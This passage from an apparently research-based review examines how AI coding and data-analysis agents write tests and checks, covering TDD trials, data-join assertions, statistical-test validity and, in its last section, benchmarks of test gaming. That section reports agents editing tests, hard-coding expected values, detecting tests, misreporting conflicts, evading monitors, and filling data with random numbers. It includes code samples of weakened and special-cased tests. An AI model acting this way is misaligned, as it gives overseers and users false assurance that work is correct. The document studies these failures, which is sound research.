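assert price(120_00, code="TENOFF") == 108_00    # checks the price
```

Five models wrote enough files for the researchers to analyse. Those files contained 44,196 print statements that displayed a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. Most of the prints showed a function's result, an intermediate value or a field of an object.

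A print statement contains no expected answer, so it can't fail when the value is wrong. The agent has to read the output and decide whether it looks right, as it would without a test file. This suggests that agents often used the files to see what the program did, not to judge it. An agent that isn't allowed to create such a file can still see the output by running a command directly. A file that only prints values isn't an acceptance test, even if its name begins with `test_`. However, the researchers counted statements in the files, which doesn't show how much each one influenced the agent's next step.

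Other experiments give better evidence that tests can help when they give a pass-or-fail result and the agent acts on it. TDFlow did much better with human-written tests than with its own, and the models in Yu and colleagues' experiments did better with tests they could revise than when they only reread their code. The benefit depends on the model, as *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) found with a web-building agent. Rounds of testing and repair raised the agent's score by about 16 points with Claude Sonnet but did not consistently help with Qwen3.5, where wrong test results led to unnecessary repairs.

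### Before or after the code

The main argument for writing tests first is that a test can't copy a mistake from code that doesn't exist yet. The clearest support comes from Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that tests written from the task description alone caught more faults than tests written after the faulty code.

Agents that wrote tests first wrote better tests, but they did so in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description. Such a conversation would produce equally good tests if it began after the code was finished. The advantage comes from hiding the code from the agent that writes the tests, and writing the tests first is one way to do that.

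Tests written from both the description and the code detected only about 2 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code once they could see it. Writing more tests didn't make up for this. When a prompt showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the code and asked it to question and correct its own tests, it wrote 7,789 tests, but they detected fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

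Writing a test first doesn't guarantee that the test is independent of the code. If the agent has already planned the program, a mistake in the plan may end up in both the test and the code.

One argument for writing tests after the code comes from the programmer Yossi Kreinin, quoted in Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), a post comparing the effects of different testing instructions. Kreinin says that someone who has seen the code knows which parts look obviously correct and which are hard to follow, and can aim tests at the difficult parts. It is harder to know where those parts will be before the code is written.

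These arguments concern different parts of a test. Seeing the code can help an agent choose inputs. In the shop example, an agent that sees `subtotal > 100_00` has a good reason to test an order of exactly $100. But seeing the code can also mislead an agent about the expected outputs, as Prasad and colleagues found when they showed models a faulty program. An agent might therefore do best to choose some inputs after writing the code but leave the expected outputs to a fresh session.

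### What agents do when told to use TDD

An agent told to use test-driven development (TDD) doesn't necessarily do so. Liang and colleagues compare access to tests before coding separately from an observed red step, in which the tests are run and fail before the code is written. An agent can have the tests from the start without ever seeing them fail.

In a small trial, Böckeler, of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, tested whether an agent followed TDD instructions and how they affected its work (*TDD inside the agent loop*, August 2026). She had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build three new programs of different sizes, with and without the instructions. Every run had to reach at least 80% test coverage. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the finished programs and their tests without being told which had been built with TDD instructions.

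None of the TDD runs followed the procedure perfectly. Sometimes the agent skipped the red step, and sometimes it wrote more code than the current test required, so the next test passed immediately. Böckeler points out that the agent already has the full requirements, which makes it hard to write code for only one test at a time. She also questions what a red step can prove when only the agent looks at the failure.

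Some of the agent's tests compared the program with itself. For the discount code, such a test might look like this:

```python
expected = price(120_00, code="TENOFF")
assert price(120_00, code="TENOFF") == expected
```

The test fails if `price` doesn't exist and passes as soon as it does, whatever price it returns. So an agent could write this test, watch it fail, write the function, and watch the test pass without learning whether the discount is correct. Running the test against a dummy version of the function first would expose the problem, because the test would pass when it should fail.

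The next table shows one of Böckeler's comparisons. The task was to turn rows of data into a checked report. In the "test-first" runs, the agent wrote its tests before the code but didn't work through them one at a time. The last column is Opus's average score out of ten.

| Instructions | Tests | Lines of program code | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TDD | 107 | 497 | 0.70 million | 8.0 |
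| Test-first | 90 | 484 | 0.62 million | 8.0 |
| No TDD | 75 | 330 | 0.77 million | 7.5 |
| TDD | 29 | 207 | 2.10 million | 6.5 |
| Test-first | 62 | 348 | 0.27 million | 6.0 |
| TDD | 25 | 142 | 2.02 million | 6.0 |

Averaged by task, the TDD runs used about 3.0, 4.9 and 8.5 times as many tokens as the runs without TDD. The extra tokens came from repeatedly writing one test, a little code and then another test. Writing the tests first did not itself add tokens in these runs. The totals count the whole conversation again at every step, and providers usually charge less for text the model has recently processed, so the difference in price was probably smaller.

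The TDD programs were much shorter, but this doesn't necessarily support Willison's argument about unnecessary code, since a program can also be shorter because it is missing something. Opus marked both programs down for crashing on malformed input instead of returning an error that the rest of the program could handle. If an agent doesn't test for a behaviour, it may never write the code for it.

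Across the whole trial, Böckeler found no clear improvement from TDD. On the small and medium tasks, Opus usually ranked the programs written without TDD higher. On the large task, those programs took both first and last place. Mutation scores didn't favour TDD either. In the first comparison on the medium task, they were 84% and 90% without TDD and 81% and 77% with it.

In the runs without TDD, including the test-first ones, the agent designed the whole program, including its structure, data types and edge cases, before it wrote any code or tests. In the TDD runs, the agent made a series of small design decisions and rarely reconsidered them, so the first test could determine the structure of the whole program. This explanation is plausible, but it came from Opus, which read the sessions knowing how each program had been written and how it had ranked. When Böckeler added more design and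 refactoring to the TDD instructions, one of the two resulting programs ranked first and the other last.

The rankings are uncertain because they depend on a model's judgement. All three comparisons on the medium task included the same two programs written without TDD. Opus ranked one of them higher in the first comparison and the other higher in the next two. It initially reported no correctness bugs in the program with 75 tests, but in the third comparison it reported crashes on special values such as infinity. With so few programs, changes like these can alter the apparent result.

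Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, evaluated the agent's work with tests instead of a model. They ran a compressed version of the small model Qwen3-Coder 30B on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 31% with or without instructions to use test-driven development. However, the share of previously passing tests that failed after the agent's changes rose from 6.1% to 9.9% with the instructions. The researchers suggest that the long instructions left less room for information about the project, and that the agent attempted more ambitious changes.

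This increase looks less alarming in the detailed results. Four issues account for 683 of the 799 broken tests in the TDD runs. On two of those four, the agent without TDD instructions produced no change, so it couldn't break anything. The number of changes that broke at least one test was almost the same, 26 without the instructions and about 25 with them. The experiment gives no sign that the instructions helped this model resolve issues, but the evidence that they made it break more tests depends on a few issues.

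Alonso and colleagues also gave the agent a short guide and a file listing the existing tests related to each part of the code. The share of broken tests fell to 1.8%, and the agent resolved 29% of the issues. Part of this improvement came from the agent no longer producing a change for any of the four most damaging issues. Still, a list of which tests to run may be more useful to a small model than a long description of how to do TDD.

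### Trials on larger programs

Luu ran a much larger trial with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to implement Zstandard (Zstd), a data compression standard, from its published specification. They had no internet access and never saw the tests used to grade their work. The trial compared 26 prompts, one with no extra instructions and the others with additions such as "Use test-driven development" or the name of a testing tool. Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two reasoning settings.

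Luu ranked 30 conditions by the share of runs that passed every hidden test. The TDD prompt came seventh from the bottom, while the prompt with no extra instructions did better than average. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, scored about the same as no extra instructions. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the exact order, since many of the differences could be chance.

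The TDD prompt changed how the agents worked. In 67 of the 160 runs with the prompt, they had at least one failing test before they wrote a substantial part of the program. This never happened in the 160 runs without extra instructions. Agents given the prompt also wrote about twice as many tests, though few followed the fine-grained cycle that Beck describes.

The extra tests often missed the difficult cases. For example, Zstd can split compressed data into four streams and use a small table to locate them. Agents given the TDD prompt wrote more tests of this feature but were more likely to implement it incorrectly. Some of their tests used four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass.

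Luu could not establish why this happened. Agents told to use Verus, a tool for proving properties of programs, wrote similarly weak tests. Verus has nothing to do with whether tests or code come first, so writing tests first may not have caused the problem. But one of the packaged sets of instructions also asked for red/green TDD, and agents did worse the earlier they read it. In 16 runs, the agent opened it late or not at all, and all 16 passed every hidden test. That is a small group, and an agent may be more likely to skip the instructions when its work is going well.

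With GPT-6 Astra, nearly every prompt led to a correct program, so the Zstd task could no longer show whether better testing made a difference. In a later trial, reported in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu found that the newer model passed every hidden Zstd test in more than 99% of runs at the medium setting, for about $1 each. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 63% of runs at the same setting, for $3.50. Astra also used several testing techniques more competently. When asked to test with random inputs, for instance, it generated structured data that exposed real faults, while Sol had mostly produced invalid data that the program rejected at once.

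Luu then used two harder tasks. The first, run 80 times per prompt, was to implement IMAP, a protocol for reading email stored on a server. The prompt without extra instructions again did well, and the prompts that improved on it also cost more. The second task was to reproduce Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Agents averaged about 14 rounds of work, and no prompt led to full correctness. Many testing techniques appeared to beat the prompt without extra instructions, but TDD underperformed again.

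On the Pandoc task, which had both visible and held-out tests, agents with the TDD prompt did worse on the held-out tests than expected from their visible results, judging by agents with no extra instructions. This may be because many small tests encourage an agent to handle individual cases instead of the general rule. But agents prompted to use Rust's built-in test framework also wrote many small tests, and they did not show the same pattern.

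Pandoc is a better test than Zstd of whether techniques help a strong model, but there is less evidence from it. Luu ran each condition only 25 times, which still cost about $90,000 in total at list prices. Small changes in the wording or capitalisation of a prompt can also produce very different results, and Luu did not test each technique with several wordings. The poor results for TDD could therefore be partly due to the wording of its prompt.

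The highest-scoring condition in the original Zstd trial, a short set of instructions that Luu wrote in about two minutes, suggests an alternative to the full red/green cycle. Before writing any code, the agent had to think about where subtle mistakes were likely, state other plausible readings of the specification, and devise a check that would give different results for each. For the discount code, a $100 order would show whether the rule was "over $100" or "$100 or more", and a $120 order would show whether the discount applied to the whole price. This approach includes the up-front thinking that Böckeler's TDD runs lacked and asks for tests that can distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one.

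Its top score may be partly due to chance, and the agents often ignored instructions to use a fresh session. Even when they correctly identified a risk, they didn't always write a useful test for it. In one run, the agent recognised that Zstd reads some of its bits in reverse order and that this was easy to get wrong. It worked out the expected behaviour separately, reviewed its code and wrote a test. But the test data was the same forwards and backwards, so the test passed even though the program read the bits in the wrong order.

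## Can agents write acceptance checks for data analysis?

An agent that adds a 10% discount code to a shop's software can work out in advance that a $120 order should cost $108. If the shop's owner asks how much revenue each warehouse brought in last month, neither she nor the agent has the correct figure in advance. This makes the oracle problem harder in data analysis than in most programming.

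One way around this is to invent a database small enough to analyse by hand. *Using LLM to select the right SQL Query from candidates* (2024) does this for SQL queries. Each test case contains a question, a new database with the same structure as the real one, and the result a correct query would return. A language model predicts that result because nobody has the correct query yet. However, an invented database contains only the complications its author thought of. If the agent doesn't realise that some orders ship in two parcels, it will invent one parcel per order, and a query that mishandles split orders will pass.

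Mistakes in real data are also easy to miss. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data agents, warns of silent failures, where an analysis finishes without an error but gives a plausible, wrong result. It adds that a task rarely has a single correct method. Even so, an agent can write down what must be true of the input, each intermediate table and the result, much as agents write properties and postconditions for code.

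### A join that counts orders twice

Suppose the shop has 1,000 orders that total $50,000, in a table with one row per order. A second table has one row per parcel and records which warehouse sent it. To find the warehouse for each order, the agent joins the tables, which means matching their rows by order number. But 100 orders, averaging $50, went out in two parcels, so each of them now appears twice:

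| Order | Amount | Parcel | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | $50 | 1 | North |
| 17 | $50 | 2 | South |

The joined table has 1,100 rows, and its amounts add up to $55,000. The query runs without error, and nothing about $55,000 looks suspicious. These checks would expose the problem:

```python
joined = orders.merge(shipments, on="order_id", how="left")

assert len(joined) == len(orders)                        # 1,100 rows, not 1,000
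assert joined["order_id"].is_unique                      # 100 orders appear twice
assert joined["amount"].sum() == orders["amount"].sum()  # $55,000, not $50,000
```

All three checks compare the table after the join with the table before it. They all fail, although none contains the answer to the owner's question.

The checks overlap, but each can miss faults that another catches. In the second row of the table below, another 100 orders, also averaging $50, have not shipped yet, and the agent uses a join that drops them. The dropped orders and the duplicated ones cancel out, so only the check for unique order numbers fails.

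| Mistake | Result | Row count | Unique order number | Preserved total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The join duplicates 100 orders | 1,100 rows, $55,000 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The join duplicates 100 orders and drops 100 others | 1,000 rows, $50,000 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The join only drops 100 orders | 900 rows, $45,000 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The agent uses the wrong definition of revenue | 1,000 rows, $50,000 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

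In the last row, the agent has joined the tables correctly but included $3,000 of refunded orders, which the shop's owner doesn't count as revenue. The right total is $47,000. More checks on how the rows fit together wouldn't help, because the mistake is in which orders were counted. A figure from another source, such as the accountant's monthly report, might reveal the error.

The checks can also reject good work. After they fail, the agent has to decide which warehouse gets credit for order 17. It could give the full $50 to the warehouse that sent the first parcel, or $25 to each. Splitting the amount is reasonable and preserves the total, but it leaves 1,100 rows, so the other two checks would fail. Those checks require one row per order, which the agent chose and the owner didn't request.

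### Checks that people write in advance

Most systems that run such checks get them from their designers. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *VDSAgents*, present a system in which several agents divide up the work of cleaning data, building a predictive model and evaluating it. After the cleaning, the system runs seven tests that the researchers wrote:

- The output file opens.
- The table contains rows.
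- No unprocessed missing values remain.
- No two columns share a name.
- No two rows are identical.
- The table's structure is consistent with the original.
- More than 85% of the rows are still there.

If a test fails, the system discards the cleaned data along with the code that produced it, and tries again.

These tests suit almost any table, but the ones for duplicates and lost rows would miss the faulty join. The duplicate test would pass because the two rows for order 17 name different warehouses, so they are not identical. The test for lost rows would pass because the table has grown by 10%, which keeps it above the 85% threshold.

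With GPT-4o, VDSAgents produced a working result in 95% of attempts, compared with 67% and 53% for two other systems. A result counted as working if the program ran and its predictions could be scored. On a dataset about online shoppers, the rate rose from 15% without repair attempts to 100% with up to three. However, the repairs also dealt with ordinary crashes, and Jiang and colleagues did not run the system without the seven tests, so it is unknown how much the tests contributed.

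Earth scientists can write more specific checks because physical laws constrain their results. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins but ignored how much of each grid cell was land. Its figures were within a few per cent of the correct ones, and no error appeared. The agent had a description of the data it needed, but nothing forced it to use that information.

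A similar mistake is to average temperatures over a map grid without weighting the cells by area, even though they get smaller towards the poles. Suppose one cell at the equator is at 27°C and one at 60° north, with half the area, is at 3°C. The simple average is 15°C, but the average weighted by area is (27 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 19°C. Both are plausible temperatures, so a check for impossible values would pass either one.

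Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that the software around the agent automatically insert assertions into its analysis. For example, after the agent moves data from one grid to another, an assertion would check that the total amount of a conserved quantity is unchanged within a set tolerance, just as the shop's revenue should not change after a join. Other assertions would check that the operation created no new missing values, that dimensions are consistent and that results are physically possible.

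Their proposal builds on a working system for climate data by some of the same researchers. Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues (2026) describe this system in *CMIP-Forge*. They found that instructions in the prompt did not reliably prevent physically meaningless code, so they wrote a program that inspects the agent's code before it runs. The program warns about averages that ignore cell area and flags code that fills a climate variable with random numbers, which agents had done after a failed download. The system also provides tested functions for common calculations and prints the minimum, mean and maximum of the results for reviewers.

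Kuznetsov and colleagues cite one study in which agents restricted to validated tools solved 82% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with about 5% without them. The study had only seven tasks, and it measured the benefit of giving agents correct tools, not of checking code they had written. Kuznetsov and colleagues also say that their safeguards do not prove an analysis correct. In one incident, an agent subtracted a record of past climate, based partly on observations, from a model's projection and treated the difference as climate change, although part of it was the model's bias. Like the wrong definition of revenue, this was an error in what to calculate. Each dataset was fine by itself, and only a review caught the mistake.

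### Conditions on the state of a data store

When an agent's task is to change stored data, a program can inspect the data before and after. Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issues*, do this on Bauplan, a lakehouse, which is a system that keeps tables in cloud file storage and runs queries and programs on them. Bauplan borrows branches and commits from software version control. An agent works on its own branch, every write leaves a permanent record, and the live tables change only when someone merges the branch. If the shop's owner wanted the warehouse figures as a new table, the conditions might be:

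```
Before:  the agent's branch has no table "warehouse_revenue"
After:   the table exists, with columns "warehouse" and "revenue";
         every other table on the branch is unchanged;
         the live tables are unchanged
```

These are goal conditions, like the formulas in STRIPS. Schneider and colleagues also check which commands the agent used, and a language model grades written answers that a program can't easily check.

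A language model separate from the agents under test wrote these conditions along with each task. Software rejected invalid entries, and experts examined a sample. For tasks that should only read data, the software required at least one check that nothing had changed. The researchers then used the resulting scores to improve the agents' instructions, which raised scores on held-out tasks by up to 28.6%. That gain came from better instructions, so it doesn't show how much an agent benefits from having the checks while it works.

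*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier prototype on Bauplan. An agent repairs a failed data pipeline on its own branch, which is merged only if a verifier function returns true. This protects the live tables from any fault the function tests for, but a function that tested only the conditions above would accept a table with $55,000 of revenue.

### Assertions that the agents write

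Fewer systems let the agents write the conditions. In Khurana (2026), *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, one agent divides a request into steps and writes a contract for each step, and other agents write the code. A contract can list the columns a table must have, the columns whose values must be unique, and how the number of rows should relate to the input. These conditions are enough to catch the faulty join if the first agent infers that there should be one row per order.

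The system tries each step on 10 rows, then on 100 and 1,000, before running it on all the data. This saves money, but a small sample can miss a fault. If the shop's agent tested its join on ten random orders and all their parcels, there would be about a 35% chance that none of the ten was a split order (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The system also has a monitor that uses fixed rules, rather than a language model, to check for sudden jumps in the number of rows or missing values. Khurana reports that the system's mechanisms improve results whichever model it uses, but that the system cannot guarantee that an analysis has the right meaning when there is no known answer to compare it with.

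*DataGovBench* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for cleaning and combining data. A planning agent reads the request, the table structure and some sample rows, and writes a precondition and a postcondition for each step. It arranges the steps so that each one's postcondition satisfies the next one's precondition. When the code fails, another agent identifies the violated condition and suggests a fix.

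With GPT-5, this system completed 64% of 100 single-step tasks and 60% of 50 longer ones, improvements of 15 and 14 percentage points. These figures are for the whole system, which also retrieves tested code examples and repeatedly debugs its work, so they don't show how much the contracts helped.

Contracts can also lead the agent to make unrequested decisions about the data. If one step's output doesn't satisfy the next step's precondition, the planner adds a repair, such as filling in missing values. Suppose the shop's agent required every order to have an amount, and 20 orders had none. Filling the gaps with the average order value would satisfy the condition and add $1,000 to the shop's revenue.

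There is much less evidence on self-written assertions for data analysis than on self-written tests for code. A useful experiment would measure the mutation score of these assertions, using faults like the duplicated orders. TestSuiteBench suggests that the assertions would usually be valid but miss many faults.

### Shuffling the data to create a known answer

Researchers can sometimes create a test with a known answer by removing the pattern the agent is looking for. Suppose the owner asks whether customers who use a discount code place larger orders. If the agent shuffles each column of the table separately, any real link between codes and order sizes disappears. An agent that still answers "yes" for the shuffled table isn't basing its answer on the data.

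Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tried this with GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent gave a score from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). For each dataset, the researchers ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data. They also made small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming columns or telling the agent which answer the user expected. They then applied two checks:

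- The average score on the real data had to be significantly above 50.
- The scores on the real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 0.2, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical distributions. The formula is OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx.

Five datasets passed both checks. Five failed both, with average scores below 50, so the agent had usually leaned towards "no" anyway. The remaining dataset, on Californian schools, had an average of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28. On these last six datasets, a user who ran the agent only once might have received an unsupported "yes". The agent's stated confidence was a poor indicator of how stable its conclusions were.

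The researchers designed these checks, but an agent could easily shuffle a table itself. The checks can't detect every wrong conclusion, though. Suppose regular customers place larger orders and also receive more discount codes. The link between codes and order sizes is real, and shuffling the data would remove it, so the agent would pass both checks even if it wrongly concluded that the codes caused the larger orders.

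### Choosing a valid statistical test

A program can run a statistical test without errors even when the test is wrong for the data. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 had to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the sample's purity. It detected a few extreme values but fitted a straight line anyway, and those values produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship.

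P-Bench measures how often agents make such mistakes. It has 425 tasks based on published economics and biology papers and on biostatistics teaching materials. The agent receives a question, a dataset and a description of the data, but no suggested method. It writes and runs its own analysis, then reports a p-value and a conclusion. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and values below 0.05 count as significant in P-Bench. The hidden answers come from rerunning the reference analyses, and experts reviewed every task. The 222 hard tasks require more careful methods or contain problems such as faulty data.

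P-Bench scores each answer in two ways. The looser score requires only the right conclusion about significance. The strict score also requires a p-value close to the reference, after converting both to a scale that measures strength of evidence:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2), with a difference of less than 0.5

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the reference p-value is 0.04 (z = 2.05), an agent that reports 0.01 (z = 2.58) reaches the right conclusion but narrowly fails the strict score. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

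| Model | Easy: right conclusion | Easy: strict | Hard: right conclusion | Hard: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 76.9 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

There are only two possible conclusions, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better on the hard tasks. Fisher-R1, a small model the researchers trained on simulated problems with known answers, did better on them but still met the strict standard only a third of the time.

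Miao and colleagues examined 213 failures by a smaller version of Fisher-R1. The agent had specified the statistical model or study design wrongly in 78 cases and mishandled problems in the data in 65. They found no case in which it chose the right data and model but got the p-value wrong, so calculation errors were not the main cause.

The researchers acknowledge that several methods can be defensible for the same question, so the strict score may reject some good analyses. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.4. Still, a check that the code ran, or that the p-value lay between 0 and 1, would have passed most of these wrong answers.

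P-Bench did not ask agents to write checks, but the tumour example suggests that a useful check would rerun the analysis with a rank-based test and fail if the conclusion changed. A check that only detected the extreme values would have added nothing, because GPT-5.4 had already noticed them. After a failure, the agent would have to justify its choice of method or report that the result depended on it, though the failure wouldn't prove which method was right.

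### What can be made executable

For most parts of a request, a program can check some things only after a person or an agent has decided others.

| Part of the analysis | What a program can check | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Order numbers are unique and the dates cover the whole month | Whether these are the right records |
| Joins and cleaning | Row counts and totals are as expected | What each row represents and how to treat split orders |
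| Changes to stored data | The new table exists and the others are unchanged | Whether the table is ready to publish |
| Definitions | The code follows a written definition of revenue | What counts as revenue |
| Statistical method | The conclusion survives a change of method or the removal of extreme values | Which method suits the data and the question |
| Final report | Each figure matches a computed result | Whether the figures answer the question |

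A report can pass every check in the middle column and still fail on the last decision. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026), which proposes contracts for agents that query databases, acknowledges that an agent can follow a permitted plan and report the result faithfully but answer the wrong question.

Some decisions become executable once someone has made them. If the owner says that refunded orders don't count, the agent can add this check:

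```python
assert revenue == orders.loc[~orders["refunded"], "amount"].sum()
```

An answer of $50,000 now fails, because the orders without refunds add up to $47,000. But the agent can write this line only if it asks about refunds or finds the shop's written rule. Zhou and colleagues observe that words such as "growth" and "risk" have several reasonable meanings, and agents typically pick the most likely one because they have no reliable way to decide when to ask.

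## How often do agents weaken tests or satisfy them without meeting the goal?

An agent that misreads a request can write a test that contains the same mistake, and then pass it. For example, it might count refunded orders as revenue and report a wrong figure without realising. An agent can also get a false pass by weakening the test, or by satisfying it without doing the work the test is meant to check. Published rates for these last two behaviours range from under 1% to 86%, largely because researchers count different things in very different situations.

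### Three routes to a false pass

Suppose the agent's program for the 10% discount code, TENOFF, still charges full price, so this test fails:

```python
assert price(120_00, code="TENOFF") == 108_00
```

One way to get a pass is test weakening, which means changing, skipping or deleting the test:

```python
assert price(120_00, code="TENOFF") == 120_00    # the agent changed 108_00
```

Another is building to the test. The agent leaves the test alone and writes code that satisfies it without implementing the discount:

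```python
def price(subtotal, code=None):
    if subtotal == 120_00 and code == "TENOFF":
        return 108_00
    return subtotal
```

An agent that writes its own tests has a third option, which is to write a weak test from the start:

```python
assert price(120_00, code="TENOFF") <= 120_00
```

In all three cases, a customer with a $200 order still pays full price. Comparing versions of the test file can reveal the weakened test, and reading the program can reveal the special case for $120. The test that was weak from the start leaves no edit to detect, so someone has to compare it with the owner's request and notice that it would pass even if the program gave no discount.

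Each route can also reflect an honest correction or an ordinary failure. An agent may change an expected value because the value was wrong, write a program that handles only some orders because it failed to handle the rest, or write a weak test because it failed to produce a better one. Researchers who want to count deliberate shortcuts have to exclude these cases.

### Tests that contradict the instruction

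*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests in one of two ways so that no program that follows the instruction can pass them. For the discount code, a "one-off" alteration would change the expected price from $108 to $109. A "conflicting" alteration would keep the line that checks for $108 and add another that checks for $109 on the same order.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench issues, they discarded any altered test that still passed with the project's real fix or with no fix. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description. The agents could still edit the test files, and they received feedback after each failed submission.

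Any pass therefore breaks the instructions. The table shows how often GPT-5 passed.

| | One wrong expected value | Two contradictory values |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench issues | 76% | 54% |
| Short LiveCodeBench problems | 2.9% | 1% |

The 2.9% is three problems out of 103. On the SWE-bench issues, more capable models generally passed more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Sonnet 3.7. Agents were more likely to pass the impossible version of a task if the original was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand a large project fairly well even to take a shortcut in it.

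The agents' methods differed by developer. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI's models also wrote code that detected the test, counted how often the test had called it, or returned objects that counted as equal to whatever the test expected. A ban on editing tests doesn't prevent these three methods, because they leave the test file unchanged.

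Agents sometimes pass an impossible task by correcting a faulty test. In one example, an altered test for the machine-learning library scikit-learn required something that could not be true in Python. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion, which made it correct again, and explained why in a comment. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) notes that many of the violations in ImpossibleBench are corrections of this kind, which are arguably desirable even though the instructions forbid them.

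An agent may also have a reason to trust a wrong test, since tests in real projects often contain requirements missing from the issue description. This may be why GPT-5 passed more often when the test had a single wrong value, which the developers could have intended, than when it had two contradictory values. The agent was still at fault, because it had instructions to report such conflicts. But the 76% combines corrections made against instructions, misplaced trust in the test and deliberate tricks.

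### What reduced the violations

Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions and working conditions. The table shows the share of impossible tasks that agents passed, so a lower share is better.

| Change | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop if a test is wrong, instead of telling it to pass all tests | Conflicting short problems | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: over 85% to 33% |
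| Use the strict wording instead of a looser one | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
| Let the agent end the task by asking for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; little effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Allow one submission instead of several | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models: 38% to 33% |
| Hide the tests | SWE-bench | Almost no passes |
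| Make the tests read-only | SWE-bench | Prevents edits, but not code that recognises the test |

With the strict wording, agents solved about as many of the unaltered short problems as before. Hiding the tests made agents worse at ordinary SWE-bench tasks because it removed useful feedback. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests.

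Letting OpenAI's models ask for a human made a large difference, although the strict wording had already told them to stop. In the standard set-up, an agent that reported a faulty test still received another failure message and another turn. Part of GPT-5's 54% may therefore be due to the lack of an effective way to stop. An agent working for the shop's owner could face the same pressure if its scaffold keeps it running until every test passes.

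A second model can also check a record of the agent's work for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' trials, Claude models caught 86–89% of the violations on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench issues. In one undetected case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed an altered test that contradicted the issue and justified this as preserving compatibility with older versions. The justification was plausible enough to pass the monitor's check, and it may have been sincere.

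### Newer models

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025, and later results don't suggest the problem has gone away. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks in an experiment from September and October 2026. Some agents edited the test file and others rewrote the program to satisfy the bad test. Among 264 cases of cheating by three models, the agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 (27%).

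The researchers had also asked the models how they would behave in 200 written dilemmas. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut. Across models and levels of pressure, stated willingness to take shortcuts correlated only weakly with actual cheating (rank correlation 0.30, which could be due to chance). The comparison is loose because the dilemmas differed from the coding tasks, but it is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it would do.

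METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly available model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. On METR's software tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. The highest figure counts cheating attempts as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding those attempts didn't solve the problem, because it removed some of the most informative tasks. METR considered none of the figures reliable.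 OpenAI described the cheating in its system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

Agents also cheat on tasks other than coding. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues to the answers in tasks such as creative writing, protein design and working out where a photograph was taken. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer agents and acted on a smaller share of those they found. Looking up an answer is different from weakening a test, but the result suggests that more capable agents may also be better at finding shortcuts.

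### Problems that an agent can solve honestly

Impossible tasks show what an agent does when no honest solution can pass the tests. Gabor and colleagues measured how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists, as it does for most real tasks. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each with a file of visible tests and a script to run them, both of which the agents could edit. The researchers held back up to ten tests per problem, looked for edits to the test files, had language models judge the solutions, and reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

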